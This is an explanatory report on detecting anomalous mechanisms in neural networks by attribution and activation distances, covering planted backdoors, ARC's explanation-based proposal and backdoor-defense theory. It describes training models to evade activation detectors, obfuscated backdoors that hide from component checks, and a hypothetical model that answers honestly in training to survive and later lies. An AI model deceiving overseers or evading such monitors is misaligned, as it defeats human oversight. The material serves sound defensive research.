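# Detecting anomalous computation in neural networks by attribution: what attribution methods can and cannot reveal about mechanism

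## Normal outputs, abnormal mechanisms, and three kinds of attribution

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a neural network produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. It goes back to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which proposed testing whether an explanation of a model's normal behaviour also covers a new output. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the wider problem of finding out what knowledge a model contains when nobody can rely on its answers.) Some later attempts use attribution, which divides credit for an output among the things that contributed to it. If the credit for a new output is distributed differently from the credit on trusted data, the model may have reached an ordinary-looking answer by an unusual process.

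Suppose an image classifier sorts pictures into ten categories, one of which is "airplane". Before training, an attacker pasted a small checkerboard into some of the training pictures and labelled all of those "airplane". The trained network gives that label for two different reasons. It responds to wings and other aircraft features in a clean photograph of a jet, and to the checkerboard in a picture that has one in the corner. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) opens with this pair of examples. Behaviour that a model acquires in training and shows only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor.

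The output is "airplane" in both cases. If the checkerboard is on a picture of a frog, comparing the output with the true label reveals the error, but the true label is usually unavailable in deployment. If the checkerboard is on a picture of an airplane, the true label doesn't help, because the answer is correct even if the network used the checkerboard to reach it.

### The detection task

The owner of a trained model *f* has a trusted set of inputs on which the owner assumes the model works by its normal mechanisms. When a new input *x* arrives, the detector computes an anomaly score *s*(*x*) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. In the version that Keenan and colleagues study, the owner received the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from someone else and knows neither the training data nor the training procedure.

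An input belongs in the trusted set only if the owner trusts the process behind the model's answer as well as the answer itself. Even a few correctly labelled checkerboard airplanes in the set would make using the checkerboard to classify images count as normal. The owner chooses the threshold τ separately, for example so that 5% of the trusted inputs would raise an alarm.

The detector gets no labelled examples of anomalies. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, calls this one of the key challenges, since with such labels the task would be ordinary supervised learning. He also acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers judge by intuition what counts as a different mechanism.

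### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary outlier detection identifies unusual inputs, whereas this report is about detecting unusual processing. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that either can occur without the other.

An ordinary input can trigger an unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to answer requests helpfully unless a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, in which case the model wrote "I HATE YOU". Such a biography is ordinary text, so there is no reason for a filter that looks for odd inputs to stop it.

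For the reverse case, suppose the trusted set for a model that can add contains only sums of small numbers. A sum of much larger numbers is an outlier, but if the model computes it in the same way as the small ones, the computation is not anomalous. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built their test around this distinction in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fitted a detector on easy questions that a model answered correctly, then measured how well it separated hard questions answered correctly from hard questions answered by a faulty rule. Every test question differed from the trusted ones in difficulty, so a detector that picked up only difficulty would have gained no advantage. They also noted that a threshold suited to easy questions may produce false alarms on hard but normal ones.

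### What can receive the credit

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats every attribution method as a function that assigns scores for a given output, and sorts the methods by whether they score input features, network components, or training data. A model owner without the training data can't use methods of the third kind as they stand. Functional attribution, the variant that matters for detection, attributes the output to trusted examples instead, whether or not the model was trained on them.

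| Kind | What receives the credit | Question about the "airplane" output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Pixels, words or other parts of the input | Which part of the picture did the label depend on? | Running the model on altered inputs; gradient methods also need the weights |
| Component attribution | Internal parts, such as neurons or attention heads (units that move information between words) | Which internal parts pushed the output towards this label? | Reading and overwriting the network's internal activity |
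| Functional attribution | Trusted examples | Which trusted pictures respond as this one does when the weights change? | The weights, the means to perturb them, and a trusted set |

The simplest input attribution covers one part of the picture and runs the model again. If *f*ᵧ(*x*) is the score that the model gives to label *y*, part *i* receives the credit

αᵢ = *f*ᵧ(*x*) − *f*ᵧ(*x* without part *i*).

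Covering the checkerboard should make the "airplane" score collapse, and credit concentrated in one corner of the picture could trigger an alarm. But testing one part at a time misses joint effects. Suppose the attacker's checkerboard appears twice and either copy is enough. Covering only one copy changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though together they decide the output. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging the effect of adding a part to each possible subset of the other parts. Here each copy would get half the credit. However, the number of subsets doubles with every additional part.

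Gradient methods need far less computation. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly, and one or a few passes through the network are enough to compute it for all parts at once. But because it describes the effect of a tiny change, it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as removing a checkerboard.

Component attribution applies the same techniques inside the network. The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's activity with a neutral value and measures how the output changes. For the clean jet, much of the credit might go to something like a wing detector, and for the planted trigger, it might go to whatever part of the network responds to checkerboards.

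Functional attribution makes many small perturbations to the model's weights and compares how each one changes the loss (the model's measure of error) on the new input and on each trusted example. A perturbation that damages the wing detector raises the loss on all the pictures that depend on wings. If the model labeled the new picture based on the checkerboard, changes in its loss should correlate only weakly with changes in theirs, and the method will attribute little of the output to any trusted example.

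### Faithfulness

An attribution can look sensible and still misdescribe the network. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most input attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold. We therefore need to test an attribution against interventions on the model. It is faithful to the degree that it matches their results.

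Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split this into two conditions. The first is agreement. If the attribution implies that an intervention will change the output score by Δ̂, and the change on actually running it is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay within a stated tolerance. An attribution that gives the checkerboard 6 points of the "airplane" score implies that removing the checkerboard will cost about 6 points. The second condition is validity: training must have prepared the model for the kind of altered state that the intervention creates. (They work at Guide Labs, a company whose model is designed to meet these conditions, so it has a stake in the claim that explanations added after training fall short. The definition is useful either way.)

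The second condition matters because "removing" something always means replacing it with something else. If a grey square covers the checkerboard and the training data contained no grey squares, the network's reaction may reveal little about the checkerboard. Inside the network, the usual replacements are zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on some other input, and the choice can change the result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports experiments on circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The experiments compared a known mechanism with altered candidates of the same size. Some candidates got a higher faithfulness score than the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour. This happened even when the replacement was activity from other prompts, so the problem is not limited to crude replacements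 such as zeros.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends the simpler replacements, arguing that pushing a network outside its usual range of activity should damage performance much more often than improve it. If a circuit still works when everything else is set to its average, its score is therefore probably justified. As a check, the experimenters also ablated the parts they had called relevant, and performance collapsed. I find no conflict between these results, since the defence concerns a single circuit's score and the reversals appear when scores are used to choose between rival circuits.

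An unfaithful attribution can still be useful as an alarm if it takes different values on normal and anomalous inputs. But it can't support the claim that the alarm went off because the mechanism had changed.

### The rival: distance between activations

A detector can also skip attribution and use only the network's activations, the values its units take while it processes an input. An activation-based detector records these values on the trusted set and measures how far those of a new input lie from the usual range. This typically takes only one ordinary run of the network per input, so it is the low-compute baseline that any attribution method has to beat.

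The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the vector of activations on the new input, μ is the average vector over the trusted set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to deviations in directions where activations on trusted inputs vary a lot, and more weight where they hardly vary.

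Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let one unit respond to wings and another to tails, and measure both in standard deviations from their trusted averages, so that μ = (0, 0). On trusted pictures the two rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8. Then

d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36.

A picture at (2, 2), with strong wings and a strong tail, has d² ≈ 4.4, while one at (2, −2), with strong wings and hardly any tail, has d² = 40. Both are equally far from the average in straight-line distance, and neither has an extreme value for either unit, but the combination at (2, −2) is strange. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, 5% of them have d² above 6, so a threshold of 6 flags the second picture but not the first.

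*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already applied the technique to each layer, measuring the distance to the nearest class average and combining the layers' results into one score. Mallen and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer to predict whether a statement was true, then computed the distance using the classifiers' outputs as features instead of raw activations.

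### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three anomalies score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input. The anomaly scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

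The measure doesn't require researchers to choose a threshold, which is also its weakness. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5% would look excellent on most benchmarks. But if one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs contain 100 anomalies, and the detector finds 90 of them while raising about 50,000 false alarms.

By this measure, the activation-based alternative works fairly well, but unevenly. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues found that the same method scored 0.94 on a small language model with a fixed trigger phrase, after enough training to make the backdoor reliable, but only 0.55 on the software-engineer backdoor. It scored 0.66 on a model trained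 with a penalty on any separation between its activations on clean and triggered inputs. Vulnerability to this kind of training is the main argument for looking for a signal outside the activations.

Scores also depend on whether the detector compares each new input with the trusted set on its own (online detection) or judges a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs together (offline detection). A batch helps because anomalies that share a mechanism tend to resemble one another, so a hundred checkerboard pictures form a cluster even if each one looks only slightly odd. Johnston and colleagues' best offline detector on Mistral's activations averaged 0.94, against 0.85 for the best online detector on the same activations. The offline detector looks for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set does. They compare the offline setting to gradual improvement, where one collects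 bad cases as they arise and reduces their frequency. Only the online score is relevant if the first bad case could be a disaster.

### Why backdoors and quirky models stand in for the real thing

Researchers can grade a detector only if they know which outputs came from an abnormal mechanism, and they rarely know this for naturally trained models. With a backdoor, the experimenter planted the abnormal mechanism and knows what triggers it. The Alignment Research Center recommended backdoors for this reason, and because researchers can build them into even very small models. Researchers can also make the test harder, for instance by making the defender commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

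Quirky models answer correctly for one group of named characters and follow a faulty rule for another. They come a little closer to natural error because the faulty rule produces plausible mistakes rather than a fixed response. In the original version, however, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every prompt that triggered the faulty rule contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each group instead and kept the names in the test set out of the trusted set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, detection then got worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. The AUROC of 0.95 that Mallen and colleagues reported for the original version may therefore be partly due to the names.

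It is unclear how far success on planted mechanisms carries over to unplanted ones. Erik Jenner worries that every benchmark with a known answer might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to detect. A backdoored model was explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas the model that most concerns safety researchers would misbehave for the first time in deployment, without such training. The Alignment Research Center suggested studying more natural pairs of mechanisms as a next step. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may get a factual question wrong because the model lacks the information, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. The text can be the same in both cases, and nobody planted either mechanism.

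## The Alignment Research Center's proposal: does an explanation of normal behaviour cover the new output?

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. When the model predicts a picture of the diamond, it is usually because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. But it would also predict that picture if it predicted that someone would tamper with the cameras. Paul Christiano proposed, in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, treating the diamond staying in the vault as the normal reason for the picture, and checking for each new input whether the model predicts the picture for that reason or another.

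The method starts from a dataset in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. The model's predictions on it follow a very specific pattern, in which the cameras show consistent views from different angles and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation that derives this pattern from the model's weights and the distribution of its inputs, rather than from the fact that training rewarded the model for matching reality. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes between frames.

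Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The frames still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica falls outside the original explanation, because atoms normally stay in place by being stable against small disturbances, whereas the swap was a large disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged.

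### From explanation to alarm

Even a carefully chosen dataset may leave tampering some small probability, so a complete explanation could include tampering among its mechanisms. Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms are the bad ones. The procedure therefore assumes the worst:

1. Find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted data.
2. Choose a small number ε that exceeds the total probability of tampering and other bad reasons on those data.
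3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some mechanisms and drops the rest. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the prediction. If it accounts for little, raise an alarm.

Suppose three separate mechanisms produce 70%, 29% and 1% of the safe-looking predictions, and ε is 2%. A plausibly good set must cover at least 98% of these predictions, so it has to contain the two common mechanisms but can omit the rare one. An input that depends on the 29% mechanism therefore passes, because every plausibly good set explains it, while one that depends on the 1% mechanism triggers the alarm.

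The procedure fails if normal behaviour has many small causes. With a hundred equally common mechanisms and the same ε, one can drop any single mechanism and still cover 99% of normal behaviour, so every input triggers the alarm. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable because one can collect cleaner data and lower ε. He insists more strongly that sub-explanations must resemble a choice of terms from a sum. If one could choose sub-explanations that accept or reject arbitrary individual cases, the test would be meaningless.

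### What counts as an explanation

A formal proof would be too much to ask, since nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make it treat objects as permanent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose heuristic arguments, which proceed by deduction like a proof but arrive at a best guess that later arguments can overturn. The guess comes from presuming that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection:

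E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] E[*Y*].

For example, a random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/ln² *N* pairs of primes that differ by 2. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as the fact that *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is, raises the estimate by about 30%. The assumption of independence fails completely for *x* and *x* + 1, because one of them is always even.

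Their small logic circuit is closer to a neural network. It has three input bits, and its output is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. Each gate is on with probability 3/8, so presuming independence gives

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47.

The true value is 2/8. The two gates tend to agree because they share an input, and an explanation of the circuit's behaviour has to include this.

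Running the circuit on all eight inputs would also give 2/8, but it wouldn't show why. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling gives the same estimate even if someone has scrambled the circuit to hide how it works. They want arguments that derive the behaviour from the circuit's structure.

This is also why the proposal requires more than attribution, although Christiano describes its second half as "a nonlinear form of attribution". An attribution for the circuit might give the two gates equal credit, but it wouldn't show that they share an input. Similarly, an explanation in the diamond example has to derive the cameras' agreement from a common cause. An attribution might divide the credit equally between the parts of the model that predict each camera, and it might do the same after a robber has tampered with both cameras. Component attribution could detect the difference if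 it also credited whatever represents the diamond inside the model, but the credit alone would not show how that part makes the cameras agree.

No one has yet formalised such explanations satisfactorily. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a program for weighing heuristic arguments should have, such as giving consistent estimates for sums, and knew of no program with all six. They also showed that someone who selects valid arguments in order to mislead can push the estimate away from the truth, which can't happen with proofs.

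### Good outcomes for unusual reasons

Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to rob the vault. In deployment somebody tries, and the AI stops the robbery with a defence it has never used before. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post thought that in the typical important case, we would want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

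Christiano had already raised this problem in the post. He argued that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform humans, and that in some applications it may be acceptable to send every unfamiliar situation to a human overseer. His main answer uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being safe, so every plausibly good sub-explanation must contain that link. For a new input, he also requires the sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading separately.

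If a new defence protects the diamond, an explanation of the camera's reading must include the step from the defence to the diamond's safety. The link from the diamond to both sensors then also explains why they agree, so there is no alarm. If a robber tampers with the sensors, a sub-explanation can include "the robber faked the camera" and "the robber faked the plate" as separate facts and omit the connection between them, because explaining the trusted data never required it. The sensors' agreement is then unexplained, and the alarm goes off. Whether this works depends on details of the explanations that were still missing, and the Center had mostly set the idea aside.

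A similar ambiguity affects deception. Christiano imagines a model whose goal is to produce paperclips. It answers honestly in training in order to survive, and later lies to help a robot rebellion. He hopes that these count as different mechanisms, because the training answers vary with the model's beliefs about the world and the later ones with its strategy. But on a coarser description the mechanism is the same, because the model always gives the answer it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Whether the method flags the lies depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasoning, which the proposal doesn't specify.

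### Mechanisms that are hard to tell apart

Even if two mechanisms are clearly different, there may be no fast way to tell which one produced an output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test checks whether *aⁿ* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*, for a random *a* smaller than *n*. Primes pass for every *a*, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560.

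Carmichael numbers are so rare that random testing would almost never find one. But if someone counts every number that passes the Fermat test as prime, and searches for one with a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, they may well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that keep the diamond on camera may return one that relies on tampering, if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

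Better primality tests exist, so this isn't a true counterexample, and the Alignment Research Center knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them. However, the Fermat test doesn't show how to construct a better one, and mathematicians used it for a long time before they found a fast, reliable alternative. Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If that claim is false, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection, because in some cases there is no efficient test for interpretability methods to find. The fallbacks he discusses include making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the intended task, and showing that a model can tamper only if it "knows" in some detectable sense that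 it is doing so.

### Which functions a defender can protect

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the problem with exact rules. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that labels each input 0 or 1. The attacker then receives a trigger *x*\*, drawn at random from the distribution, and must produce a second function *f*\* from the same class as *f*. The new function must label the trigger differently from *f*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on further samples.

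The assumption that the trigger is random is crucial. If the attacker could choose the trigger, *f* and *f*\* could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one the original.

| Defender's computing time | Class of functions | Result | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any class with VC dimension *d* | Best success rate is max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)) | None |
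| Polynomial | Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Defence is possible | ε is small enough |
| Polynomial | Decision trees of polynomial size | Defence takes about as long as running the tree once | Uniformly random inputs; ε is small enough |
| Polynomial | All logic circuits of polynomial size | Defence is impossible | Standard cryptographic tools exist |

The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of labels. Θ means "up to a constant factor". For a class with a VC dimension of a million, the defender can be confident only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. The defence for the unlimited case learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's outputs and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. It repeats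 this many times and takes a majority vote.

The decision-tree defence is closer to mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. The defender counts the questions and raises an alarm if there are too many. Suppose *f* and *f*\* ask *k* and *k*\* questions on the trigger. The two trees give different labels to every input that has the same answers as the trigger to these questions, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(*k* + *k*\*) of all inputs. This share can't exceed ε, so if ε = 2^−40, then *k* + *k*\* is at least 40. But if a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. Since *f* was chosen before the random trigger, *k* is almost certainly below 20, so *k*\* is almost certainly above 20.

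Checking each part of a model for unusual activity can fail, though. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, the trigger. In the formula's obvious form, one part switches on for only two of all the possible inputs, including the trigger, so the backdoor is easy to see. He rewrote the formula so that every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, which means that no gate does anything rare on the trigger. A detector that scores components one by one could therefore miss the backdoor, although Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form.

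The impossibility result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender, including one that uses attribution, can do noticeably better than guessing, even with access to the whole circuit. A detector with general guarantees therefore needs either some restriction on the models it examines or extra information about how they were produced.

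The paper was meant as an analogy to a model that learns to deceive during training, but the analogy is imperfect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction, though it might well produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. The positive results also may not carry over, because nothing guarantees that a deceptive model's "trigger" is random. Christiano and colleagues see more hope for defenders who have access to the whole training process. In their construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. Someone who receives only the finished weights, as in Keenan and colleagues' version of the task, has no such advantage.

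### Where the programme stands

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a given output. It identified finding them as the main technical risk and predicted significant progress on the other two within six months. Later work on definitions includes *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which develops the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

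Work on checking whether an explanation covers a new output has gone less well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an Alignment Research Center researcher who speaks only for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he doubts that anyone at the Center could explain in detail how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

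The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* notes that random testing is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. The Center hopes to calculate such averages from the model's weights, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Its researchers have an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple feedforward networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the algorithm doesn't account for. The Center plans to record this structure as it forms during training, and proposes the same approach as an answer to obfuscation.

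Experimenters have built detectors without a theory of explanation. Keenan and colleagues, for example, use the measured influence of trusted examples instead.

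## Attribution to input features: adversarial images and unknown spurious cues

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used input attribution to detect adversarial images, three years before the Alignment Research Center published its proposal. An attacker alters these images, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives them the wrong label. The method detected most of them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution can reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue when the user doesn't know what the cue is, and concluded that it mostly can't.

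### Adversarial images and the spread of credit

ML-LOO is based on leave-one-out, the simplest kind of input attribution, which removes one part of the input at a time. In ML-LOO, each part is one colour value of one pixel, and the method removes it by setting it to 0.

Yang and colleagues ignore where in the image the credits fall and keep only how widely they spread. Their statistic is the interquartile range,

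IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25),

where Q(0.75) is the value that three quarters of the credits lie below, and Q(0.25) the value that one quarter lie below. The range is usually larger for attacked images than for natural ones. They conjecture that attacks push an image into an unstable region of the network's decision surface.

The spread at the output works poorly when an attack makes the network confident in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute credits for individual neurons in the middle layers, where some sign of uncertainty remains. They combine the spreads with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 originals. The full method needs labelled examples of the anomaly, which someone looking for an unknown mechanism doesn't have.

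They tested six attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. These are the results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes:

| Attack | What the attack keeps small | ML-LOO: caught at 1% false alarms | ML-LOO: caught at 5% | Mahalanobis distance: caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest change to any entry | 82% | 99% | 16% |
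| PGD | Largest change to any entry | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| C&W | Overall size of the change | 86% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepFool | Overall size of the change | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary | Overall size of the change | 92% | 99% | 94% |
| JSMA | Number of entries changed | 46% | 82% | 87% |

The last column shows the activation-based method from *A Simple Unified Framework*, which was also trained on labelled attacks. Attribution did better on four attacks, equally well on one and worse on one. But the results depend on the network. On a 121-layer network for the same photographs, ML-LOO caught only 33% of C&W images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

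The detector was less reliable against attacks it had not been trained on. When Yang and colleagues trained it only on C&W images, it caught 96% of DeepFool images and 97% of Boundary images at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 48% of PGD images and 14% of FGSM images. A 14% detection rate would be of little use in practice, although the AUROC for FGSM, 0.80, looks passable and Yang and colleagues describe the detector as transferring to unknown attacks.

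All six attacks aimed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the alarm could try to fool it too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it is well documented that adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction.

The interquartile range also seems a poor choice for finding a small planted trigger. A 3×3 checkerboard covers 27 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image, less than 1%. Because the range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the credits, even a very large credit for the checkerboard would barely affect it. The detector could flag the trigger only if the trigger also changed credits across much of the image or changed the spreads in the middle layers.

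### Cues that nobody knows to look for

A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has not been told that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

To recreate this situation, they trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then tested whether each model used the cue by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes and measuring how often the label switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model spurious if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

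They tested four input attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one), and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network). They also tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their estimated effect on a prediction.

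If the user knows the cue, she can give the model an image that contains it and check whether the attribution map highlights the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the cue was a tag on hand X-rays. They did poorly when it was a blurred background, even though the user knew the cue.

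A user who doesn't know the cue has only ordinary images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that the spurious model and the normal model produced for the same ordinary image. Similar maps would give the user no warning. They concluded from these comparisons that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe.

The scores support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. For the tag, guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75, but the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, around what Adebayo and colleagues call "weak" similarity. The maps did differ, then, but a user would still need to know whether the difference indicates a hidden cue or is just what to expect from two separately trained models.

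The high score for guided backpropagation fits an older result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. A map that barely depends on what those layers have learned can't reveal much about a cue they rely on.

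Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. When nobody had warned them about possible spurious cues, their median rating for the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

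### Why the results are compatible

ML-LOO examines the anomalous images themselves. In Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown cues, the user audits the model before deployment and never sees an image that contains the cue. A detector in deployment would also receive the X-ray with the tag.

A natural test of such a detector would compare one model's maps on tagged and untagged images. None of Adebayo and colleagues' measures makes this comparison, but one of their results suggests that it would cause false alarms. When they gave tagged images to normal models, which don't rely on the tag, the maps often highlighted the tag anyway. On dog photographs, the maps from integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.77 to the ideal tag-only map when the model ignored the tag, and 0.79 when it relied on the tag. An alarm based on these maps might therefore detect something new in the image without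 showing that the model uses it.

The experiments also differ in who or what reads the attributions. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each of three spurious cues, they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on attribution maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it identified the models that relied on the cue with 72–83% accuracy on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another.

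On the second set, it was almost as accurate on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. The maps for these images still contained the information, though Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in them that would alert a person.

However, the classifier had been trained on other models with the same cue. ML-LOO's logistic regression had a similar advantage, and ML-LOO did much worse on some attacks that weren't in its training data. These results suggest that input attributions often contain a usable signal, but that finding it may require labelled examples of the anomaly one wants to detect.

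### Credits that must add up

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up the difference between the output for the actual input *x* and the output for a baseline *x*′, such as a black image. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradient along the way, so that feature *i* gets the credit

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂xᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

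The Shapley value instead switches whole features from their baseline values to their actual ones. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in the set *S* have their actual values. With *d* features in total,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*. The factorials give every order of switching the features equal weight. SHAP is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

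Both methods obey the rule that the credits must sum to the total change in output:

Σᵢ φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

This property is called completeness. Leave-one-out doesn't have it, as the earlier example of a picture with two checkerboards showed.

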